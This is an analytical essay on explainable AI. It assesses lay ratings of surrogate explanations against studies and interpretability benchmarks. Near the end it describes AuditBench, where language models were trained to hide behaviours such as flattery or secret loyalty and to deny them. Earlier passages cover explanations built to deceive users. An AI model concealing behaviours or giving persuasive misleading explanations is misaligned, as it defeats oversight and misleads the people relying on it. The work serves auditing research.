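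Explanations are *social*, because people adapt them to what the listener already knows. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to mention whatever they thought the listener didn't know.

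People find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless they are also given a cause. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class got about the same.

These findings suggest that a good explanation of a network would be short and answer a particular person's question, which favours local surrogates. Miller proposes that a system should keep a separate model of its decisions just for explaining them. He accepts that this model may be only an approximation, but doesn't say how close it must be.

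### Useful explanations and correct ones

Knoks and Raleigh suggest in an aside that Miller would let lay people's reports decide whether a simplification is legitimate. They also suggest that Miller's paper confuses the structure of an explanation with the pragmatics of giving one, the mistake Durán warned against.

For most of his paper, Miller does not treat lay people's acceptance of an explanation as a test of whether it is correct. He describes explainable AI as revealing the underlying causes of a decision, and he separates finding those causes from choosing some of them and conveying them to someone. His complaint about experts concerns how useful an explanation is to lay users, not whether it is correct. He also calls truth necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. On this reading, we can use people's everyday habits of explanation to choose which of the true causes to mention.

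Miller goes further in a footnote, where he counts a fact as meeting the truth condition if the listener merely considers it likely, so "your income was too low" could meet it because the applicant already believed it. He also writes that if the goal is to win people's trust, a designer could rank simplicity, generality and agreement with prior beliefs equal to likelihood or even above it. If we want people to act in some positive way, he suggests, it may be better to give a less likely but more convincing explanation.

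Even there, he calls the convincing explanation less likely, so he is not claiming that an explanation is correct because it convinces people. Knoks and Raleigh's criticism is fair to those passages but not to his main argument. A bank could cite those passages to defend a reassuring explanation that it knew was probably false.

The more important disagreement is about how hard it is to find the causes of a decision. Miller thinks this is often the easiest part of explaining it, because the causes are well understood and the underlying model gives access to them. That is true of the loan network and many older rule-based systems, but finding the causes is the hardest part when the system is a large neural network.

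One of his own examples shows the difference. A program identifies spiders and beetles by features such as the number of legs. Its explanation for labelling a picture "spider" and not "beetle" is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. This is brief and contrastive, and it suits a listener who understands that feature. If a neural network had instead learned to recognise spiders by the webs behind them, the same explanation would be false, though just as brief, contrastive and suitable.

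### The argument against lay reports

Knoks and Raleigh's agreement with Durán suggests how they might have argued for their aside:

- A surrogate oversimplifies if it drops or distorts something about the network that matters to its users' conclusions.
- Whether it has done so depends partly on what the network does.
- People's opinions of an explanation depend on what they see and what they expect. They would be the same if a different network had produced everything they saw.
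- So people's opinions cannot show by themselves that a surrogate does not oversimplify.

To test this on the loan example, suppose we show people the applicant at (1, 0, 0), who has a high income, low debt and an ordinary postcode. We tell them that the bank approved her loan and that its rule is "approve when income is high". Any of these three networks could have made the decision:

| What the network approves | Decision at (1, 0, 0) | Fidelity of the income rule |
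|---|---|---|
| High income, unless debt is high and the postcode is flagged | approve | 87.5 per cent |
| High income with an ordinary postcode | approve | 75 per cent |
| Anyone with an ordinary postcode | approve | 50 per cent |

In the last row, the applicant's income did not influence the decision. But the raters see the same applicant, decision and rule in every case, so their ratings can't depend on which network the bank uses. Most would probably find the rule satisfying, because they expect banks to consider income.

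They could do better if they saw more decisions. Only the bank's real network, in the top row, approves the applicant at (1, 0, 1), and only the network in the last row approves the one at (0, 0, 0). Someone who knew all three decisions could work out which of the three networks the bank had. But the evidence would then be the decisions, not a lay person's finding an explanation convincing.

The argument also applies to experts, because a computer scientist who saw only the applicant, the decision and the rule could not tell the three networks apart.

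The audience may still be relevant. The purpose of a surrogate helps determine which omissions matter, so Durán's distinction between structure and pragmatics is less clear for simplifications than for explanations in general.

### Why a wrong explanation can feel right

Some psychological research suggests that people favour simple explanations more than the evidence supports, so their expectations may not be a helpful guide to which explanations are accurate.

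Miller describes a study in which people read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. They preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a lack of exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus together. That could be a sensible judgement of probability, since three separate problems at once would be a coincidence. In 2007 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested this by telling some participants how common the diseases were, using figures that made the separate causes together more likely than the single one. The preference for a single cause weakened but did not disappear. People chose the combination only when it was much more likely, although stating its probability outright weakened the preference for a single cause further.

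If people judge surrogates in the same way, their ratings will favour those that leave out too much, such as "approve when income is high" when the complete rule has three factors. But people also seem to prefer a longer explanation when it makes a better story. Miller reports that when people had to explain why Fred went to a restaurant, they rated "he was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "he was hungry". The longer explanation can't be more likely, because whenever it is true, the shorter one is true too.

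People also tend to explain a thing by features that seem to belong to it. They say spiders are scary because of their legs, and seldom because their own parents were afraid of spiders. Likewise, an applicant's income may seem more like a fact about her than the bank's flag on her postcode does. If so, people will find it natural for an explanation to mention income and will not notice that it omits the postcode.

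Reports of understanding have a similar weakness. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that people were much less overconfident about plain facts, such as the names of capital cities. An applicant at (0, 1, 1) who says she understands her refusal may discover that she doesn't when asked what would happen if her income rose.

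Using an idea to explain things can also make it seem more probable. In another study that Miller describes, participants learned a claim from psychology that was new to most of them. Those who listed observations that the claim could explain then thought it more likely to be true than those who made no list, even though they had received no new evidence for it. An applicant who uses the income rule to explain her friends' refusals might likewise become surer of the rule.

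People can be wrong about the causes of even their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour much as an outsider would, by naming a cause that seems plausible.

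Applicants have even less information when they explain a network, and they may also describe it as if it were a person. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Their descriptions are good evidence of how people explain behaviour, even though the shapes had no intentions.

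Nisbett and Wilson compared many shoppers' choices, so they could detect an influence of position that a shopper could not detect by thinking about a single choice. The bank can make the same kind of comparison much more easily by changing one input and running the network again.

### Do higher ratings mean better understanding?

Ratings might still be useful if people gave higher scores to the explanations that taught them more. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some saw the decisions of neural networks that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and others saw the decisions of networks that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

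In one test, students saw an input, the network's output and an explanation. They rated the explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They also predicted the network's output for an altered version of the input. If the ratings measured understanding, students who gave higher ratings should have made more accurate predictions.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted a model's output more accurately when they rated its explanations more highly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for film reviews and −2.6 to 5.3 for personal records. They point out that this does not show that there is no relationship, because the study was too small to rule out a gain of five points for each step on the scale, which would be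 useful.

Comparing the methods also gave mixed results. For personal records, LIME had the highest average rating (5.36) and was the only method that clearly helped, raising accuracy by about 11 points. It also had the highest rating for film reviews (4.78), but accuracy there rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. A method that explained each decision by citing a similar known case had the lowest rating for personal records. Yet with both kinds of data combined, it was the only method that clearly improved predictions about altered inputs.

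One film review shows how a reasonable-looking explanation can fail to help. The network classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one of the methods gave only the word "bittersweet" as the reason. In the altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words also changed. The explanation applied only to reviews that contained "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict that the network would class the altered review as negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers for this review were right.

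In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed ordinary internet users photographs of meals, along with an AI system's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The system explained its judgement with either four photographs of meals it considered similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

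In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the system's advice and explanations. Each person saw both kinds of explanation and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the system's answer* | | |
| Trust in the system | 3.55 | 3.40 |
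| Correct predictions | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| *Judging the meal* | | |
| Trust in the system | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements when the system was right | 78 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Correct judgements when the system was wrong | 63 per cent | 48 per cent |

When people judged the meals themselves, they trusted the system more with the ingredient lists, and 63 per cent preferred it with them. But they were worse at noticing the system's mistakes when they had the lists. A designer who chose the more popular explanation would therefore have left people more likely to follow bad advice.

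People's preference also reversed between the two experiments, although the explanations were almost the same. If people's preference made an explanation legitimate, the photographs would be better for predicting the system and worse for judging meals, even though people predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preference reversed because the tasks differed in how much effort people put in. People predicting the system's answer had to study the explanations, while those judging meals could ignore them and accept the advice.

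In a third study, 11 people talked through their reasoning as they judged the meals. One said that with the ingredient lists "you can see what it's detecting but not why", yet found those explanations more trustworthy.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, they had simulated the AI system, so there was no trained network that the explanations could describe correctly or incorrectly. The experiments show that trust is a poor guide to how well people catch mistakes, but helping people catch mistakes is only part of what we want from a surrogate. Overall, people who saw explanations judged more meals correctly (74 per cent) than people who saw only the advice (68 per cent).

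### Trust in misleading explanations

The explanations that people liked so far were at worst unhelpful, but researchers have also built misleading ones to see whether people would trust them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations that hid a system's biases, as in fairwashing, and showed them to experts in the field where the system would be used. According to Buçinca and colleagues, these experts trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw a misleading explanation as when they saw one that revealed the bias.

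These people were experts, who should be more likely than lay people to notice that something is missing, so the result is more worrying. It also supports the view that the problem with ratings is that raters lack information about the system, not training.

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used Miller's findings as a guide to deception, writing that "knowing what people want from explanations means knowing how best to deceive them". They gave 50 people maps showing several routes and their travel times. Participants chose a route, saw an AI system recommend one of the routes, and then chose again. The recommended route was usually longer, and the system's explanation gave no real reason to take it.

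| Style of explanation | How often people switched to the recommended route | Share who chose to install it in their car |
|---|---|---|
| A long, general text about distance, traffic signals and so on | over 43 per cent | 40 per cent |
| A comparison with slower routes only | over 43 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Formulas for calculating travel time | 15 or 18 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Flattery | 15 or 18 per cent | 4 per cent |

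Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once, but they had several opportunities to do so. Masters and colleagues also tested a system that gave a bad recommendation with no explanation, only a list of routes in order of speed. People followed its recommendation 10.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, if each choice were independent, someone given ten recommendations would have about a two in three chance of switching at least once. The difference between 10.7 and 43 per cent is better evidence that the explanations worked, though the stakes were low and the plain list differed from the other systems in more than one way.

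The success of the one-sided comparison shows that a contrastive explanation can deceive people through its choice of foil, even when every statement in it is true. The recommended route is faster than the ones the comparison mentions. A bank could deceive the applicant at (1, 1, 1) in the same way by comparing her only with people who have less debt. If the bank has to answer the question she asks, she can protect herself by choosing her own foil, such as the colleague with an ordinary postcode.

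The popularity of the long text is harder to reconcile with the finding that people want only a few selected causes. Flattery, the most sociable style, did badly. So designers can't infer from everyday habits which explanations people will accept from a machine, let alone which are correct.

A bank might also mislead people without meaning to. Suppose it tests the three rules that tied on fidelity and publishes the one people rate highest. If people dislike hearing about postcodes, the bank will publish a rule that doesn't mention them, although nobody decided to hide anything. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area between accident and intent, where people ignore or exploit the known limits of an explanation method. The bank would enter this grey area if it learned that its ratings favoured rules without postcodes and kept choosing rules by those ratings.

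### What lay judgement can establish

This evidence shows that lay reports are a poor guide to the network, but they can still be very good evidence about the people who need the explanation.

When an applicant asks a bank to explain its neural network's decision, only she knows which contrast she has in mind. Miller cites user studies in which people often asked why a system had *not* done something, and an explanation of what it did do might not answer that question. Once the applicant names the case she is comparing with hers, the bank can run the network on both and find the difference.

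Lay people can also show whether an explanation is intelligible, though it is better to test their understanding than to ask them about it. Miller describes the philosopher Douglas Walton's proposal for *examination dialogues*, in which the explainer asks new questions to check whether someone has understood. A bank could ask applicants what the network would decide if their income rose or their debt fell. If most of them answered incorrectly with the complete rule in front of them, the bank would have to write the rule more clearly, however accurate it was.

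Lay people's objections can reveal which omissions matter, if they are told what the surrogate omits. Suppose loan applicants accept "approve when income is high" as an explanation of a bank's network without knowing that the network also uses their postcode. The bank then tells 100 of them that the rule omits both debt and postcode, and 90 object to the missing postcode while 20 object to the missing debt. That would be a good reason to count errors about postcodes more heavily when choosing a surrogate. The formulas for trading fidelity against simplicity don't specify these weights. But the bank must first study the network to find the omissions before it can ask applicants about them.

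Their own accounts can help with that search. If the refused applicant says her postcode must be the reason, because her colleague has the same income and debt and got a loan, she may have noticed something the bank's developers never thought to test. She could be mistaken about her colleague's debt, but the bank can test her claim about the postcode by running the network on (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). If she is right, those two decisions refute the income rule, even if many people liked it.

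Knoks and Raleigh were therefore right that lay reports can't be the basis for deciding when a surrogate is a useful simplification. Such reports can be grounds for rejecting a surrogate, because one that users can't follow, or that omits what they most want to know, is no use to them even if its fidelity is high. Users' approval is weaker evidence, because they might have approved of the same sentence even if the network had ignored income.

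## Where the views disagree, and what networks with known workings show

If we set aside lay reports, four kinds of criterion remain for judging whether a surrogate explains a network. The surrogate might have to include every difference-maker, match the network's mechanism, survive comparison and testing, or serve a stated purpose. Supporters of all four would reject the rule "refuse everyone", but they disagree about most surrogates that people use.

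### Four disagreements

The views disagree about whether anyone can know what a surrogate left out without already understanding the network. Knoks and Raleigh doubt it. Schuster and Boge add that we usually have no correct explanation to compare with, and that consistency is in general the only way to make explanations more trustworthy. Yet an auditor who doesn't know the bank's mechanism can still catch the income rule's mistake if she thinks to try (1, 1, 1). Researchers could test this by hiding a flaw in a network without telling investigators what it is. Knoks and Raleigh are too pessimistic if the investigators find the flaw about as often as people who know what to look for, but their doubt is justified if the investigators find it only after a hint.

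Müller and colleagues accept a surrogate whose outputs match the network's, whatever mechanism it implies. Durán wants more than matching outputs, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi. A wrong mechanism matters to an applicant only if it leads to wrong predictions on other inputs. Researchers could test this by comparing surrogates that fit familiar inputs equally well, to see whether those with the right mechanism make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. If they don't, matching behaviour is enough for everyone except people who alter the network's internals.

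Parker would judge each surrogate by its purpose, and Schuster and Boge take a "strongly pluralist stance" on which type of explanation is best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each network has one ideal explanation, which other explanations match to varying degrees. Both views could be right, since there might be one standard of truth and several of usefulness. In practice, one standard would be enough if the same surrogate were best for debugging, advising applicants and detecting discrimination. If the ranking of surrogates changed from one use to another, each use would need its own test.

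The last disagreement is about whether a good record is enough reason to trust a surrogate, or whether it needs validation before anyone relies on it. Knoks and Raleigh think a good record is sometimes enough to trust a network, and someone might say the same of a surrogate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network that only makes predictions to an oracle, which we can believe only for outside reasons, such as its past accuracy. They say researchers who study mechanisms instead want reasons from the content of the explanation.

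A record with no mistakes can be weak evidence that a surrogate matches the network. If one applicant in a hundred is at (1, 1, 1), the income rule has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes on the first 100 applicants, and a 5 per cent chance on the first 300. To find out whether extra checks are worth requiring in addition to a good record, we could follow surrogates with equally good records as the mix of inputs changes, and see whether those that passed the checks beforehand fail less often.

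Experiments on the first two disagreements need networks whose workings are already known. Researchers either build such a network to a plan, as we did with the loan network, or alter an existing one.

### Networks that follow a written program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The compiler converts each operation in the program into a small block of the network, orders the blocks so that each can use the results of earlier ones, and writes out the weights.

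One of Lindner and colleagues' programs calculates the fraction of letters so far in a text that are x. The compiled network first marks every x with a 1 and then averages the marks. Its internal memory has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. An explanation method that locates the marks in any other dimension is wrong. The network can therefore directly test whether a method finds the mechanism, though Lindner and colleagues left the testing of methods to later work.

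Compiled networks are unusually tidy, with a separate place in memory for each variable and most weights set to zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow a chosen program, aiming for something closer to an ordinary network. They assigned each of the program's variables to a part of the network. During training, they swapped values between inputs, as in tests of causal abstraction, and rewarded the network when a swap had the same effect as in the program.

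That was not enough, because parts with no assigned variable could still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped values in those parts too, and penalized any change in the output. In a loan network trained this way, one unit would have to encode F (high debt and a flagged postcode), and swapping the values of unassigned units would never change a decision.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the collection's 86 networks. They scored each method on how well it separated the connections in the imposed circuit from the rest. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and measures the effect on the output, did best. They could statistically distinguish its results from those of every other method except a version of *attribution patching*, which estimates the same effect from gradients.

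ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network to switch off. If one score from each method were picked at random, ACDC's would be better about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison found no significant difference between the two, but a known mechanism made a better test because the earlier comparison relied on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, which might have been wrong.

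Even when researchers impose a mechanism on a network, they can be sure of it only under certain interventions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the values of parts outside the circuit with average values, the output stayed the same. When they used zeros instead, the output sometimes changed. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

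### Does a circuit that behaves well have the right parts?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tested methods on four ordinary language models and one network with an imposed circuit. For the ordinary models, they could only ask whether a proposed circuit behaves like the whole network:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how far the network scores the right answer above an alternative. N is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced by values from a contrasting input, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If f is 1, the circuit accounts for the whole difference in scores. The benchmark's *circuit-model distance* is the average of |1 − f| over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

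For the network with an imposed circuit, Mueller and colleagues could check the parts directly. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it. Both columns below are for the same task, completing a sentence with the right name.

| Method | Finding the known circuit (1 is best) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) |
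|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, values from contrasting inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching found the circuits that behaved most like GPT-2, but on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Across the ten methods tested on both GPT-2 and the known circuit, the correlation between the two rankings is about zero, or 0.35 if exact patching is excluded.

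The comparison suggests that a circuit can match a network's behaviour and have the wrong parts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The columns come from two different networks, and we would learn more from both scores on the same one. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may have hurt its results. The test on GPT-2 replaced values with ones from contrasting inputs, which favoured methods that did the same.

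The benchmark also suggests that one standard may not serve every use, because the best method depends partly on the goal, even among people who study mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted to find the parts that help a network do a task well, and others wanted every part that affects the task, including those that make performance worse. The benchmark measures the two separately, and a method that learns which connections to keep did better on the second measure than on the first.

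In another part of the benchmark, researchers look for a particular variable inside a language model. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one. If a model does the same, replacing its carry with the zero carried in 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, distributed alignment search, which did best on most of the benchmark's variables, matched this prediction in 54 per cent of swaps on average and 65 per cent at the best layer. In a smaller model, Gemma 2, no method did better than chance.

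Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't read. We can't tell which is true of an ordinary model, but we could with a compiled network, because we would know whether its program had a carry variable.

This ambiguity also affects later progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants beat many earlier scores for circuits in ordinary models, but the results include no scores for the new methods on the known circuit. Entrants also raised the scores for locating variables by using non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can match an algorithm to an untrained network, so these higher scores might come from the maps.

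### Data with known relevant features

Other researchers control the data instead of the network. They generate data in which they know which features are related to the right answer, train a network on it, and check whether explanations pick out those features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes several examples, including brain scans with artificial lesions and pictures in which the colour of one part of an object indicates the object's class.

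A network may not use the features its designers had in mind. In an example from *OpenXAI* (2022), the right answers depend on features A and B, but a network has learned to rely on C and D. An explanation that correctly names C and D would count as wrong if it were judged against A and B.

*Suppressor variables* create a similar problem even when the network has learned its task perfectly. Suppose a bank wants to estimate applicants' regular income. It has records of each person's total deposits and of the one-off payments, such as gifts, included in that total. A network can subtract the one-off payments from the total. If one-off payments are unrelated to regular income, they can't be used by themselves to estimate it. But they are a difference-maker for the network, because adding £500 to the record of one-off payments, without changing total deposits, lowers its estimate by £500.

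Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues have built several benchmarks around such variables. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used a linear problem. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) added non-linear problems with images, where parts of the background can act as suppressors, and compared explanation methods with random baselines. In these benchmarks, an explanation is correct if it picks out features that are statistically associated with the answer, so one that mentioned one-off payments would be a false positive.

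That standard is sensible for a doctor who will assume that a highlighted region of a scan is diseased, but it is wrong for Knoks and Raleigh's question, because an explanation of the bank's network that left out one-off payments would fail Sullivan's elimination rule. These benchmarks test what we can learn about the world from an explanation, so to test what we can learn about the network, researchers also have to establish which features it uses.

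*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tries to supply correct explanations of individual outputs, which is closer to what an applicant needs. It describes its method as the first faithful one for tabular data, and also adapts it to data that change over time.

### Finding a hidden flaw

In the experiments most relevant to Knoks and Raleigh's doubt, the researchers conceal something from the people who use the explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They altered some of the training images so that a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always appeared with one particular answer.

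They then tested whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to untagged images it had put in other classes and counting how often it switched to the tagged class. They classed a network as flawed if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class.

When the researchers knew about the signal and could see it, as with the tag, heatmaps could reveal that a network relied on it. Heatmaps were less effective for blur. They also raised false alarms, suggesting that normal networks relied on the signal when they didn't. To simulate someone who doesn't know about the flaw, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of flawed and normal networks on images without the signal. None of the methods conclusively revealed the flaw.

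They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the classifier's predictions. No explanation helped people detect a flaw if they had not heard that there might be one. Only one kind helped the people who had, and only when the signals were visible. That kind measures how much a network relies on a concept the user specifies, so users have to suspect the right concept first.

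These results support Knoks and Raleigh, but the test with unaltered images is hard to pass. The loan network refuses every low-income applicant, whatever their postcode, so an auditor who studied only those refusals would not learn that postcodes matter. She would do better to try a wider range of inputs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also challenges the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective.

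Investigators have since looked for hidden flaws in language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. They took some of their tools, and the idea of training a model on made-up documents about its own behaviour, from a 2025 auditing study by Marks and colleagues.

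The investigator was an AI agent that could question a model and use additional tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 per cent |
| A helper that writes many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0 per cent |
| A helper that writes many varied prompts for the model to continue as the user | 53.2 per cent |
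| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3 per cent |

The three best tools generated varied prompts without needing access to the model's internals. So investigators who don't understand a network can still discover an unknown flaw in it more often than Knoks and Raleigh's argument suggests. But even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agent failed 42 per cent of the time.

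The agent did less well with tools that read or changed a model's internal states, though some of these helped with certain models. Such tools give only fragments of a mechanism, so this isn't a fair test of whether a surrogate should match the mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good clues that the agent failed to use. They know which behaviour they gave each model but not how the model produces it, so they can't check an explanation of the mechanism.

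### Do these results carry over to ordinary networks?

Nobody designs the mechanism of an ordinary network, and it may be much less tidy than that of a compiled one. A method that looks for variables in single units would easily find F in a compiled loan network, where F has its own unit, but it could miss F in a trained network that spreads F over several units. Lindner and colleagues made some of their compiled networks less tidy by squeezing the variables into fewer dimensions, so that less important ones had to share space.

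Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their networks were. In the example they show, the weights had nearly the same distribution as in a network trained on the same task in the ordinary way. They also removed the parts that ACDC rejected, and the resulting change in accuracy was closer to that of ordinary networks for their networks than for compiled ones. These results are encouraging, but two networks can have similar distributions of weights and still organise their calculations differently.

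All these networks are also very small, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for larger models, but argue that a method that can't find a circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

That seems likely but not certain. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks until every swap worked perfectly, which may be why the gradients were very small. This could have hurt methods that rely on gradients, and ordinary networks might not have the same problem. Plain attribution patching did poorly on their 16 networks, yet three versions of it scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on the known circuit in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. If a method's performance varies that much between networks with imposed circuits, we should be cautious about extending its results to networks without them.

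Auditing results also depend on how researchers install the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents. The same tool gave only a modest improvement on models trained on conversations, and that improvement largely disappeared under the stronger of the two methods used to train models not to confess. Reading internal states raised success from 40 to 47 per cent on some of the models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on comparable models trained on conversations. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know which kind it resembles, if either.

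Benchmarks with an imposed circuit also have only one right answer, but an ordinary network may contain several mechanisms that each reproduce its behaviour. A method that finds only one mechanism could score perfectly on these benchmarks and still mislead people about an ordinary network. Researchers could build networks to test for this. For example, they could check whether a method reports both the joint-check and separate-check mechanisms in the combined loan network.

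Experiments on built networks are therefore better for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. To confirm that a method works on ordinary networks, researchers would have to show that methods that do well on built networks also make better predictions about ordinary ones.

### A comparison that could decide between the criteria

One experiment could provide evidence on all four disagreements. Researchers would collect many surrogates for many networks, both built and ordinary, and score each surrogate in advance on every criterion. These include its fidelity, whether it passes elimination, how well it matches the effects of internal swaps, how far it agrees with other methods, and how highly users rate it. Each surrogate would also have a stated domain of validity.

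Other people, who had not seen the scores, would then choose new inputs, alter the networks' internals, and ask users to make decisions using the surrogates. The researchers would count the failures and see which scores had predicted them best. They would also have to record how much each domain covers, because a surrogate with a very narrow domain will almost never fail within it.

We can do a very small version of this with the loan network. In the table's new branch, 30 per cent of applicants are of type (1, 1, 1), and each of the other seven types makes up 10 per cent. The last column gives the average value of the advice to refused applicants with low incomes, assuming their four types are equally common. As before, a loan is worth 10, getting a better-paid job costs 4 and paying off a debt costs 3.

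| Surrogate | Fidelity over the eight inputs | Fidelity at the new branch | Correct predictions with the first unit stuck at 0 | Average value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve when income is high | 87.5 per cent | 70 per cent | 8 of 8 | 3.5 |
| Approve when income is high and debt is low | 87.5 per cent | 90 per cent | 6 of 8 | 4.5 |
| Approve when income is high, unless debt is high and the postcode is flagged | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 7 of 8 | 5.25 |

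The first two rules have the same fidelity over the eight inputs, but the debt rule does better at the new branch and gives better advice. It does, however, hide the role of the postcode. With the first unit stuck at 0, the income rule does best. The complete rule makes one mistake there, which an engineer could avoid if she knew that the unit carries out the exception. She can't learn this from the rule, because it gives the intact network's outputs correctly but doesn't describe which part of the network does what.

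We would learn most from a large experiment that compared surrogates that tie on one score and differ on another. If, among surrogates with equal fidelity, those that better matched the network under internal swaps made fewer mistakes on new inputs, that would favour requiring the right mechanism. If a good match under swaps predicted only what happens when someone alters the network, most users wouldn't need it. If different scores predicted failure in different uses, there would be no single standard. Repeating the tests as the inputs changed would show whether checks made in advance add anything to a good track record. Knoks and Raleigh's doubt would be justified if nobody could state a reliable domain of validity for an ordinary network without first working out its mechanism.

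None of the studies above makes this comparison in full. Mueller and colleagues come closest to comparing behaviour with mechanism, but they did not test users' decisions. Adebayo and colleagues combined known flaws with a study of users, but they compared explanation methods rather than criteria for judging them. Hase and Bansal compared ratings with users' predictions but did not check the mechanism. Schuster and Boge left to future work a test of their two robustness criteria on cases with known correct explanations. That test would be a smaller version of the experiment.
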